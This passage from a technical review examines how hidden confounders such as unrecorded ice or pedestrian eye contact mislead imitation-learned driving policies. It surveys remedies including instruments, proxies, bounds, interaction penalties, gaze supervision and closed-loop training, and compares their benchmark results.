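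In the log, 90% of early-braking approaches were on ice, so their crash rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%. Only 10% of late-braking approaches were on ice, so their crash rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%. If braking were set independently of the road surface, half the approaches in each group would be on ice, and the crash rates would be 5.5% for early braking and 20.5% for late braking.

| Who or what decides when to brake | Crash rate |
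|---|---|
| The recorded drivers, who see the ice | 7.0% |
| A perfect clone, which brakes early half the time | 13.0% |
| A policy that always brakes late, as the logged rates suggest | 20.5% |
| A policy that always brakes early | 5.5% |

The clone brakes early exactly as often as the drivers did, but it crashes almost twice as often because it brakes early on the wrong roads. Pessimism about rare actions makes no difference because each action makes up half of the log.

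### Why a better representation is not enough

An encoder φ computes its representation from the recorded state s. If the log describes icy and dry approaches identically, φ must give them the same value however it was trained. Merging further states does not help either, because the crash rate for a merged state z is an average of rates that are already misleading:

$$P(\text{crash}\mid z,a)=\sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=z}P(\text{crash}\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid z,a).$$

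A better training method cannot solve this problem. In a second, hypothetical world, all roads are alike and drivers toss a coin to decide when to brake. Early braking there leads to a crash 9.1% of the time and late braking 4.9%, perhaps because braking early causes rear-end collisions. Both worlds produce the same log, so a training method that uses only the log will treat them alike, even though braking early is right in the first world and wrong in the second.

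Splitting the log into environments can at least show that something is wrong. In a region where only 20% of roads are icy, the logged crash rates would be 7.2% for early braking and 2.1% for late braking. The relation between braking and crashing therefore differs between regions, and a test for invariance would reject it. The test could not find a stable relation to replace it, because that relation involves the ice, which the log does not record. The brake-indicator case was easier because the log contained the true causes as well as the misleading indicator.

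### Confounded decision processes

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the usual decision problem to cover such cases. In a *confounded Markov decision process*, the world draws a hidden variable U at each moment, and

$$A_t=f_A(S_t,U_t),\qquad R_t=f_R(S_t,A_t,U_t),\qquad S_{t+1}=f_S(S_t,A_t,U_t).$$

A learned policy replaces only the first equation, with a rule that uses S alone. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes U as privileged information that the demonstrator has and the learner lacks.

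Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the video game Pong. An expert program has access to the whole screen, while the learner's view leaves out the opponent. The expert tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look better in the recordings than they are. Standard deep Q-learning did not learn an effective policy from these recordings.

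Their model draws a new value of the hidden variable U at every step, which suits a brief cause, such as a sudden noise, better than a lasting one, such as ice. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the hidden variable fixed for a whole episode. How long a hidden cause lasts matters for some of the remedies.

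### When a policy can match the expert

A missing cause is not always harmful. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a policy can match an expert who has more information. Their motivating example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings include each car's position and speed but not its tail lights, which the driver behind watches.

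The test requires a causal graph that includes the hidden variables. It deletes every arrow that leaves the action, then checks whether some set of the policy's inputs blocks all remaining paths between the action and the outcome. If such a set exists, a policy that clones the expert's actions given those inputs will get the same distribution of outcomes as the expert. If none exists, no method can guarantee a match from the graph alone.

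The tail light fails this test because it affects both the driver's acceleration and the manoeuvre's outcome, and no recorded variable lies on the path between the two. The icy road fails for the same reason. In a small example by Zhang and colleagues, the driver always succeeds and a perfect clone succeeds half the time. Cloning would work if the tail light influenced the driver but not the outcome.

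Recording more can even turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one if the policy uses every recorded variable. In another motorway example, the log also includes the braking of a car in the left lane. That car reacts to the tail light and the weather, both hidden, and the weather also affects the outcome. If the left car brakes when no tail light is on, the weather is probably bad. When the left car brakes, the driver's action therefore carries information about the weather, but the clone's action does not. Zhang and colleagues measured the total difference between the distributions of the policy's outcomes and the expert's. It was 0.0018 for a policy that used only the speed of the car ahead and 0.2937 for one that also used the left car. They built the causal graph into the experiment, so it shows that this failure can happen but not that it is common in traffic.

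*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to a series of actions. Testing each action separately can give the wrong answer, because a later action may depend on the results of an earlier one that the policy could not imitate. A later action can also sometimes make up for an earlier mistake. In the paper's driving example, a camera-only policy cannot hear car horns, but if the positions of the surrounding cars fully determine when somebody honks, a policy that sees all those cars can match the driver. Without side cameras, it does no better than chance.

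Both tests require someone to supply a graph, and an engineer who has not thought of ice will leave it out. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) adds links that exist only in certain contexts. That could help with ice if the log includes the temperature, because ice cannot matter on a hot day.

### Instruments and proxies

An *instrumental variable* is a recorded variable that meets three standard conditions, which Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) give in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*: it is associated with the action, it has no direct path to the outcome, and it is independent of the hidden cause. Shao gives the example of fuel costs, which change the price of an air ticket but not people's wish to travel.

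For the icy road, a fleet operator could sound a chime at random on half of the approaches to suggest early braking. Suppose the chime raises the share of early braking from 90% to 98% on ice and from 10% to 18% on dry roads. Early braking then rises by 8 percentage points and crashes fall by 1.2 points. Dividing 1.2 by 8 gives 0.15, so switching to early braking lowers the crash rate by 15 points. This equals the difference between 20.5% and 5.5%, and it can be calculated without recording the ice.

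A valid instrument can still produce a misleading estimate. If the chime raises early braking from 90% to 92% on ice and from 10% to 50% on dry roads, early braking rises by 21 points overall and crashes fall by only 0.3 points. The estimated benefit of early braking is then 1.4 points instead of 15, because most of the drivers who braked early in response to the chime were on dry roads, where it doesn't prevent crashes. The method needs a further assumption, such as that the hidden cause does not change how much the action helps, which fails here because early braking helps only on ice.

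Few logs contain random events such as chimes, so some imitation methods use an earlier state of the car as an instrument. These methods estimate how the state affects the expert's action when a lasting disturbance, such as driver distraction, has affected both. A state from before the disturbance can serve as an instrument. Zeng and colleagues found that earlier methods, which use the state one step back, got much worse when each disturbance affected three successive actions instead of two. Their own method searches further back for a state that passes a statistical test. It worked in three simulated control tasks, none of which involved driving. If a disturbance lasts the whole trip, as an icy road can, no state in that trip is early enough to serve as an instrument.

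A *proxy* is a recorded variable that correlates with the hidden cause. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues gave a policy a noisy proxy in a simulated drug-dosing task and found that it was enough to correct the bias. On the icy road, a noisy proxy would correct only part of the bias, for example if a thermometer read "freezing" on 90% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones.

| Thermometer | Logged crash rate, early | Logged crash rate, late | True rate, early | True rate, late |
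|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 9.9% | 20.5% | 9.1% | 36.1% |
| Above freezing | 5.5% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The logged rates now favour the right action when the thermometer reads "freezing" but still favour the wrong one otherwise. A policy that followed them would crash on 7.0% of approaches, which is far better than 20.5% but worse than always braking early.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) mentions almost the same driving problem, in which unrecorded road or weather conditions affect both braking and accidents. The method combines instruments and proxies from several datasets, none of which would be enough alone, and then chooses a policy pessimistically. The datasets must share some causal mechanisms with the place where the policy will operate, and the proxies must vary enough with the hidden cause.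 For sequences of decisions, the algorithm also assumes linear models and Gaussian noise. The evidence is proofs and numerical experiments.

### Bounds and Delphic uncertainty

Without an instrument or a proxy, the log still limits how dangerous an action can be. If drivers chose action a with probability P(a), and a fraction p of those cases ended in a crash, then

$$P(a)\,p\;\le\;P\big(\text{crash}\mid do(a)\big)\;\le\;P(a)\,p+1-P(a).$$

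The lower limit is the crash probability if the action would have been harmless whenever drivers chose something else, and the upper limit is the probability if it would have caused a crash in all those cases. On the icy road, the limits are 4.55% and 54.55% for early braking, and 2.45% and 52.45% for late braking. The true values lie inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which action is safer.

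Li and colleagues turn bounds of this kind into a learning method. It uses the normal Bellman target for the recorded action and assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state for every other action. The method beat standard deep Q-learning in 12 Atari games with a restricted view. On the icy road, however, it would choose late braking, because the worst-case crash rate is 52.45%, slightly lower than the 54.55% for the alternative. The guarantee would still hold, since the actual crash rate of 20.5% is below 52.45%, but the choice would be wrong. In driving, the worst next state is usually a crash, so the bounds may often be too loose to be useful.

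Assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden cause influences drivers narrows the ranges. Suppose an engineer correctly assumes that no hidden condition pushes the chance of early braking above 90% or below 10%. The ranges then shrink to 5.1–45.5% for early braking and 2.7–24.5% for late braking, but they still overlap.

Pace and colleagues try to measure the ambiguity instead of bounding it. They train several models of the world, each with its own hidden variable, that all fit the log. *Delphic uncertainty* is the disagreement between these models about the value of an action. It is the last term when the total variance of a value estimate Q is split over the models w:

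$$\mathrm{Var}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\text{randomness of the world}+\text{uncertainty from limited data}\big]+\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w]\big).$$

More recordings reduce the uncertainty from limited data but not the disagreement between models. The method subtracts a multiple of this disagreement from the target in conservative Q-learning, so the policy avoids actions whose value depends on causes missing from the log. The icy world and the coin-tossing world differ by 3.6 points for early braking (5.5% against 9.1%) and by 15.6 points for late braking (20.5% against 4.9%), so the penalty would favour early braking, which is correct.

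That result depends on having both worlds in the collection. If every trained model fits the data with the simpler explanation, without ice, their predictions all match and the penalty disappears. Pace and colleagues vary the models' design and starting assumptions to make their predictions more likely to differ, but they use only a sample of the possible worlds, and the data cannot determine how much weight to give each one.

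The paper tests the method on a simulation of sepsis treatment and on records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays, and mentions road conditions only as a possible application. When 14 variables were hidden from the hospital data, including age and several diagnoses, the method scored 62.2, compared with 59.3 for conservative Q-learning and 59.6 for cloning. With nothing extra hidden, it scored 67.6 and conservative Q-learning scored 68.2. The penalty therefore gained about 3 points over conservative Q-learning when the variables were hidden, while restoring them raised conservative Q-learning's own score by about 9.

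### When links between recorded variables change

A hidden cause can also make parts of the state correlated. Human activity, which no sensor records, makes traffic heavier by day than at night. A policy can then learn to judge traffic by the scene's brightness and fail when a concert fills the roads at night. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) model this in *Seeing is not Believing* as a *state-confounded* decision process, in which the hidden variable affects the next state but not the driver's action or the reward. They seek a policy that does well under the worst plausible distribution of the hidden variable.

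Nobody knows that distribution, so RSC-SAC imitates a change in it. It replaces one number in a recorded state, such as the brightness, with the value from another moment that differs greatly in brightness but is otherwise similar. A learned model with a sparse causal graph then predicts the reward and next state, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and altered experience.

Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks in CARLA, each with a correlation that changes at test time. In the table, a reward of 1 equals what SAC, the standard method, earns under training conditions. DBC is the bisimulation method described earlier, and active sampling is Gupta and colleagues' method.

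| Change in the test | SAC | DBC | Active sampling | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic at night instead of by day | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Other driver slows down to block instead of speeding up | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Pedestrians cross on red instead of green | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Fast lorries and slow motorcycles instead of the reverse | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.03 |

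RSC-SAC scored almost as high in the changed conditions as in the training conditions, where its scores ranged from 0.92 to 1.06. In the task with the other driver, its score fell to 0.66 without the swapping and to 0.51 without the causal graph.

These results are unusually clear because each test reverses one known correlation. But the method was developed mainly for online training, and in these experiments the agent collected its own experience for 100,000 to 500,000 steps. Ding and colleagues write that the formulation also suits offline learning, but an offline version would have to rely on the model's predictions for altered states that the agent could never try. The states had only 12 or 24 numbers. Swapping can break real causal links as well as false ones. The method also works only on recorded variables, so it can change the brightness but not the unrecorded ice. BECAUSE's reweighting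 does not remove the bias that the ice causes either.

### Which hidden causes matter on the road?

Some things a driver notices are not confounders. A song on the radio, for example, may change how somebody drives, but it doesn't affect whether a pedestrian steps out. The list below gives four stronger candidates, with records that could reveal them.

| Hidden cause | What a policy might wrongly learn | Useful records |
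|---|---|---|
| Eye contact or a wave from a pedestrian | Driving on is safe when somebody is waiting to cross | Close-up video of faces and hands |
| The feel of the road | Early braking causes crashes | Temperature, road-weather reports, wheel slip during earlier braking |
| Horns and sirens | Pulling over is a response to slow traffic | Microphones |
| Intended route | Slowing before a junction wastes time | The navigation command at that moment |

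The driver's intended route is the easiest of these causes to record, and many driving datasets already include it. Inferring it afterwards from the car's path is riskier, because a driver who turned off to avoid an obstruction may never have intended to turn. Eye contact is probably the hardest to record, because even if a camera captures a pedestrian's nod, the driver's interpretation also depends on the pedestrian's posture and speed, and perhaps on local custom.

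Wheel slip during the current braking is a result of the action, so adjusting for it when comparing actions could introduce a new bias. Slip from earlier braking does not have this problem, and a policy with a memory could use it to detect ice. But the log also contains the driver's earlier actions, which were based on seeing the ice. A policy might learn to infer ice from the driver's early braking. It would not have that clue when it drives, because its own earlier actions would not be based on seeing the ice.

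Records of a missing cause can be useful even if the car will never have a sensor for it. If road-weather reports show which recorded approaches were icy, engineers can calculate separate crash rates for icy and dry roads, then average them according to how common each condition is. This gives the correct crash rates of 5.5% and 20.5%, so a policy that cannot detect ice would still learn to brake early.

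## Other ways to keep a driving policy from false correlations

Many driving researchers try to deal with false correlations without learning a causal representation. Some restrict the plans a policy may choose, while others change what it copies or let it practise in a simulator. Researchers have tested several of these methods on recordings of real city traffic, whereas the FUSION experiments used only MetaDrive.

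### Plans that fit the surrounding traffic

Support constraints keep a policy close to the behaviour covered by the log. Even a policy with a causal representation needs a similar constraint, because its estimated value for an unrecorded manoeuvre is a guess, however good its features are.

The usual constraints consider only the ego vehicle's own actions. Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP), the method of Selim and colleagues, also penalises plans that clash with what the surrounding vehicles did. The policy plans 3.2 seconds at a time. Write τ_e for the recorded driver's trajectory, τ̂_e for the policy's alternative, and τ_a for the recorded movements of the other vehicles. The support lost by swapping τ_e for τ̂_e in scene s has two parts:

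$$\log\frac{p(\tau_e,\tau_a\mid s)}{p(\hat\tau_e,\tau_a\mid s)}=\log\frac{p(\tau_e\mid s)}{p(\hat\tau_e\mid s)}+\log\frac{p(\tau_a\mid s,\tau_e)}{p(\tau_a\mid s,\hat\tau_e)} .$$

Ordinary constraints cover the first part, which is large if few drivers chose such a trajectory. The second part, *interaction distribution shift*, is large if the other vehicles rarely moved that way when a driver chose such a trajectory.

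Suppose half the drivers at a junction go and half wait. The crossing car crosses in 90% of recordings where the driver waits and 5% of those where the driver goes. In one recording the driver waited and the other car crossed, but the policy proposes to go. The first part is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so an ordinary constraint does not penalize this proposal. The second is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9.

The probabilities of whole trajectories are hard to estimate, so ICDP trains two classifiers instead. One receives the ego trajectory together with the other vehicles' movements, and learns to distinguish recorded pairs from pairs in which the policy's trajectory has replaced the driver's. The other classifier does the same with the ego trajectory alone. Subtracting the second output from the first cancels everything that concerns only the ego trajectory. With ideal classifiers, what remains is

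$$g_J-g_E=\log\frac{p(\tau_a\mid s,\tau_e)}{p(\tau_a\mid s)} ,$$

and the difference between this score for the driver's trajectory and for the policy's is exactly the interaction shift. The cancellation works only if both classifiers train on the same alternatives. Policy training then penalises any shift above a set tolerance.

Selim and colleagues compared three training methods on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, using the same network and data for each. The table gives the methods' scores out of 100 on nuPlan's hard scenes.

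| Training method | Reacting traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68.21 ± 0.95 | 78.42 ± 0.69 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 70.07 ± 1.08 | 78.75 ± 0.75 |
| ICDP | 72.87 ± 2.01 | 78.34 ± 1.03 |

The gain appears where other vehicles respond to the car, which is where the penalty should matter. The spreads come from ten checkpoints, 2,000 updates apart, so they don't measure how much results would vary between separate training runs. The truck trials were only qualitative and covered overtaking, following another vehicle and driving alone on curves.

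ICDP's score measures how unusual a pairing is, not how dangerous it is. For example, waiting would have been harmless in the junction recordings where the driver went and the crossing car held back, but it still gets a shift of log(0.95/0.10), or about 2.3.

The score is also an observational conditional, p(τ_a | s, τ_e), without a *do* operator, so a common cause can distort it. Suppose a police officer who isn't recorded in the log waves some drivers through and stops the crossing traffic for them. The classifiers then learn to associate the driver going with the crossing car holding back, just as they would if going had made the other car stop. The estimated value of going is also too high, because no recorded driver who went met a crossing car. Recordings in which the car crossed do produce a penalty for going, but there may be few of them if the officer was usually there.

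The two classifiers also cannot detect a familiar plan chosen for the wrong reason. For example, a policy that brakes because its own brake indicator is on still produces trajectories like those in the log.

### A better driver to copy

Staying close to the log is a poor rule if the log contains bad driving. Noguchi and Yamamoto's training data include crashes by design, so their cloning term copies a *pseudo-expert* instead of the policies that produced the data. For each position of the car, the method finds the two nearest points on the original human path, blends the trajectories that start there, and picks the standard manoeuvre closest to the blend from a set of 4,096. This gives the policy a sensible target even in positions that the human never occupied. It is an offline substitute for asking the driver what to do there, and it addresses compounding errors as well as copied mistakes.

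The results depend heavily on the target and on who generated the data. All the policies in the table use the same network design.

| Training | Collisions, ordinary trips | Route completed, ordinary trips | Collisions, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the pseudo-expert only | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, cloning the logged policy | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
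| The same, cloning the pseudo-expert | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| The same, with some data from random driving | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

Cloning the logged policy gave the fewest collisions in emergencies, but that policy made little progress on ordinary trips. The random data had the opposite effect. Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that driving straight on looks like an excellent choice when most of the alternatives in the log are wild swerves, and that the policy then does it in emergencies too. If so, the false correlation came from how they collected the data, not from the road. In a separate test that changed only the logged policies, the emergency collision rate ranged from 28.1% to 83.1%, a larger effect than most changes of algorithm have.

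The pseudo-expert also relies on the human's path still being right after the car has left it. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, argues that this may not hold, because at a place the human never visited, the log describes a different moment, when the traffic was elsewhere. Its training therefore takes only the car's sideways position in the lane from the human. Using the human's pace as a speed target gave no clear gain and led to more failures for which the car was at fault.

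### Subtracting the context

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, leave the training target alone and edit the network's features. Their concern is misleading context. If other cars brake mostly at junctions in the log, a planner may slow down at empty junctions and react late to a car that brakes elsewhere. If the log recorded the context, they could average over it, as with the road-weather reports for the icy road. CausalVAD has no such record and builds a stand-in. It runs VAD, an existing camera-based planner, over the training data and groups its internal features into 10 clusters for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the movements of other road users. A new network then trains from scratch with the cluster centres fixed. At several points it estimates C, the part of a feature vector S that the centres can reproduce, and subtracts an adjustable share G of it:

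$$S_{\text{clean}}=S-G\otimes C .$$

Treating the clusters as confounders is doubtful, because a cluster centre could equally represent a real cause, such as a braking car. The share G is trainable and the training loss is still VAD's own, so the network can keep a false correlation that helps it match the human's path. The derivation in the supplement gives the same expression for the biased and corrected predictions, so the subtraction has no clear justification. Tang and colleagues call the method an approximation, not a proof that the network can identify causal effects.

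They tested how much the planner relied on ego status by feeding it false speeds. The table shows the average distance between the planned and recorded positions, with the increase over the normal error in brackets.

| Speed given to the planner | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 m (5.1 times) | 2.84 m (5.3 times) |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 m (5.5 times) | 3.26 m (6.0 times) |
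| Zero | 6.94 m (9.4 times) | 4.80 m (8.9 times) |
| 100 metres per second | 18.31 m (24.7 times) | 6.01 m (11.1 times) |

When the planners are given a false speed, CausalVAD's error rises by fewer metres than the baseline's, which Tang and colleagues take as evidence that it depends less on the shortcut. But its error also starts lower, and the two planners' errors rise by about the same proportion, except at the unrealistic speed of 100 metres per second. Speed is also a real cause of where the car will be in three seconds, so even a planner that uses it properly should make errors when the value is false. Oddly, the supplement describes the VAD-tiny baseline as having no ego-status input.

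The other results are more persuasive. About three quarters of the scenes in the dataset involve driving straight, which could teach a planner to drive straight by default. CausalVAD reduced the error by about 27% on straight stretches and 36% in turns. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, it raised the success rate from 14.2% to 19.4%, but it still left about four routes in five unfinished or drove them with a violation.

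### Separating the route from the traffic

A car that moves left may be about to turn or may be overtaking, and its path over a few seconds can look the same either way. *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives these two reasons separate training targets. Fixed rules first construct a *nominal* path from the lane map, the navigation command and the car's current motion. This path follows lane centrelines and takes the branch that matches the command, at a speed based on the speed limits and the road's curvature. The rules don't use the other vehicles or the human's trajectory, and Wei and colleagues interpret the path as an approximation of what the car would do if the other road users were removed, written do(A = ∅).

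One network learns to predict the nominal path. A second uses the traffic to predict how the human driver's path differs from the nominal one. In use, the second network generates several possible differences, each is added to the nominal path, and a ranking network chooses among the resulting paths.

This directly addresses the problem of the fleet whose drivers always moved into the left lane before a left turn. If roadworks push the car into another lane, the nominal target still leads left because it comes from the command, not from a driver's habit. The second network lacks this protection because it copies human reactions, so it could still learn to slow down for a billboard.

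Wei and colleagues added the parts one at a time on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans against replayed traffic. The starting model, DiffusionDrive, scored 88.1. The nominal path alone scored 78.7, mainly because it came too close to other vehicles, and adding the learned reactions raised this to 89.9. The ranking network raised the score to 91.2, but it was trained using the benchmark's own score as its target. DiffusionDriveV2, which uses reinforcement learning and doesn't separate the nominal path from reactions, also reached 91.2.

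The split seems more useful in difficult scenes. In scenes where the human driver departed furthest from the nominal path, CausalDrive scored 82.3 on the newer version of the benchmark and DiffusionDriveV2 scored 72.4. However, CausalDrive's own nominal path defines which scenes count as difficult, and the test does not break any particular correlation.

### Lane centrelines and eye movements

Human drivers drift within their lane for reasons that cameras do not record, such as driving style or small steering errors. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the causal confusion comes from this noise in the training target, and that cleaning up the inputs does not remove it. They replace points on the human's path with nearby points on the lane centreline, train the network to choose a lane explicitly, and penalise plans that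 overlap the predicted positions of other road users.

The planner succeeded on 48.6% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 15.0% for VAD. In merging and overtaking scenes, plain imitation with the same basic design succeeded 14.9% of the time. Centreline targets raised this to 25.4%, lane choice to 34.1% and the overlap penalty to 54.2%.

A version without the separate imitation loss averaged 2.89 metres from the recorded path, compared with 0.87 for plain imitation, but it succeeded in 33.4% of these scenes. It still relied partly on imitation, because it used the human's path to decide which lane was correct.

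These gains could come from better training targets as much as from fewer false correlations. The overlap penalty discourages collisions directly, much as a cost in reinforcement learning does. The advantage disappears where the new targets give no guidance. On traffic signs, the method succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a planner called DriveTransformer. A pedestrian whom the network fails to detect produces no penalty, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate perception.

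Eye tracking adds something that no ordinary log contains, which is evidence of what the driver was using. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while driving in CARLA and turned each gaze point into a soft mask g over the image. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cloning}}+\lambda\,\|\phi(\psi(o))-g\|^2 ,$$

where ψ encodes the image o and φ converts the encoding into a map of which regions are most active. The second term makes the network concentrate on the regions where the driver looked. In principle, this could separate a pedestrian from the brake indicator even if the two always appeared together in the log. The car needs no eye tracker once training is over.

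The theory assumes that gaze depends only on the causes of the right action and would not change if somebody altered the distractions. Billboards violate this assumption because they are designed to draw drivers' eyes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that the assumption will not always hold, and they discarded recordings in which the driver was distracted.

With 71 minutes of driving data, gaze training improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also trained agents on 15 Atari games with and without the previous action displayed on the screen. The average gain over cloning was 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% with the misleading display, so the method helped more when there was a false correlation to avoid. The display still did damage. In *Demon Attack*, the score was 1,123 without it and 437 with it. Banayeeanzade and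 colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem, which arises over time and not from looking at the wrong part of an image.

### Letting the policy meet its own mistakes

In a simulator, a policy that brakes only when its brake indicator is already on will hit the car in front and lose reward. Closed-loop reinforcement learning can therefore correct any false rule that fails during training, even if nobody has identified it. It also lets the policy practice recovering from its own errors.

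*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed recorded scenes by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that a computer can render from new viewpoints. The policy first learned by imitation, then drove in the reconstructions, with penalties for collisions and for straying too far from the human's path or heading. Further imitation during this second stage kept its driving human-like. The policy collided a third as often as imitation methods did. On a benchmark of reconstructed scenes, *RAD-2* (2026) lowered the collision rate from RAD's 28.1% to 25.0%.

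In a more controlled comparison, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026, *DriveMLP*) trained the same small network on the same nuPlan recordings in two ways. One version cloned the driver. The other trained in closed loop and got more reward the closer it stayed to the driver's recorded position and speed. On the hard scenes with reacting traffic, cloning scored 19.50 and closed-loop training scored 74.50.

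Most of that gap exists because the cloned policy was poor. Flow Planner, a larger imitation model, scored 70.42 on the same scenes. When Canevaro and colleagues applied their training method to the encoders of three established planners, scores on another set of scenes rose by between 1.3 and 5.3 points, but they also changed the inputs and outputs.

Their evidence on ego status bears more directly on false correlations. Diffusion Planner, an imitation model, loses nearly 10 points in closed loop when given additional ego-status inputs, whereas their own policy does better with them. This is what one would expect if closed-loop practice cures the inertia problem. The policy can still use its speed, which it needs to judge stopping distances, but a rule such as "stay still if already stopped" earns little reward.

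More imitation training does not have the same effect. In *Lao Siji*, the variant trained longer on the log matched the recordings more closely than any other in its group, but it also added the most at-fault failures in closed loop.

Closed-loop training is limited by how realistic the simulated traffic is. In RAD and DriveMLP, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements during training and cannot react. *Lao Siji* describes a car that stops correctly but sets off late, so a replayed car hits it from behind. A policy trained on such events could learn to copy the human driver's timing unnecessarily. *PerlAD* (2026) addresses this by predicting how the surrounding traffic would respond. Closed-loop training can also create new habits, as it did for the maze agents that forgot the coloured signal.

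### What each remedy needs

The next table lists what each method needs beyond ordinary recorded trips and what must be true for it to work.

| Remedy | Main error it addresses | Extra requirements | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction penalty (Selim and colleagues) | Overvalued plans that clash with traffic | Tracks of the other vehicles | Recorded pairings show which plans are compatible |
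| Pseudo-expert (Noguchi and Yamamoto) | Compounding errors and copied mistakes | Simulated trips with failures | The human's path is still right after a deviation |
| Feature subtraction (Tang and colleagues) | Misleading context | A trained planner | Clusters of features represent the confounders |
| Nominal path (Wei and colleagues) | Habits that reveal the route | A lane map | The map and command define the intended path |
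| Perception targets (Huang and colleagues) | Noise in the human's path | Labels for lanes and road users | Perception is accurate |
| Gaze (Banayeeanzade and colleagues) | Attention to irrelevant objects | Eye tracking | Drivers look at causes and ignore distractions |
| Closed-loop practice (Canevaro and colleagues) | Any rule that fails in practice | A simulator | Simulated traffic is realistic enough |

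The interaction penalty is the easiest of these methods to justify for a team that has only logged data, because it was tested in a controlled comparison on real recordings. On nuPlan, it also comes close to closed-loop training. With reacting traffic, ICDP scored 72.87 and DriveMLP 74.50 on the hard scenes, and they scored 86.34 and 87.06 on randomly chosen scenes. With replayed traffic, ICDP scored higher on both sets. A later section discusses how far to trust such scores. They are weak evidence about false correlations, and of the seven methods, only the gaze training was tested with a misleading feature that the researchers had deliberately added.

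### Comparisons on the same data

The FUSION experiments compared a causal representation with older support constraints trained on the same trips, and FUSION did far better in denser traffic. But those constraints cover only the ego vehicle's own actions, and a method like ICDP might have handled the extra vehicles better. Ding and colleagues also tested their state-swapping method against active sampling, but their agents collected their own experience.

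None of the papers on the first six methods in the table uses FUSION, BECAUSE or a bisimulation encoder as a baseline. Wei and colleagues class ResAD, which scored 88.8 on NAVSIM with the same image network, as a causality-based method, but ResAD predicts corrections to a path of constant motion and does not try to identify causes. They did not test CausalVAD, whose own paper reports 87.2 on NAVSIM. CausalVAD uses only cameras while CausalDrive also uses lidar, so comparing their scores does not show which idea is better. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions for a planner with both a "causal" world model and closed-loop training than for ordinary planners, but this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

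A fair test would keep the recordings, network size and simulator fixed and train four policies: one with a causal encoder, one with ICDP's penalty, one with both and one with neither. The combination could well perform best, since the encoder changes the policy's input and the penalty changes which plans it prefers. There is slight evidence for this in the Atari experiments of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who combined gaze with OREO, a method that randomly hides whole objects during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. With the misleading display, OREO alone improved on cloning by 11.3%, gaze alone by 27.1%, and the two together by 29.3%.

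## What driving benchmark scores show

A policy that relies on a spurious correlation does well on any test in which the correlation still holds. Driving tests usually draw their scenes from the same cities, fleets or simulators as the training data, so many correlations carry over. Whether a test can detect reliance on those that don't depends on whether the car's mistakes affect the situations it encounters next, and on what the score measures.

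### Distance from the human's path

For years, researchers compared camera-based planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. In this open-loop test, a planner outputs the car's positions over the next three seconds. The main score, the *L2 error*, is the average distance in metres between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions after one, two and three seconds. A second score is the share of plans that would hit another road user.

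In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the car's past path, speed and similar readings, without camera images or lidar. Its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used camera images or lidar. The past path is a doubtful input because a human, not the planner, drove it. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path and kept only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and route command. The table compares their network with two camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD.

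| Planner | L2 error | Hits a road user | Hits the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same, with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at the present speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

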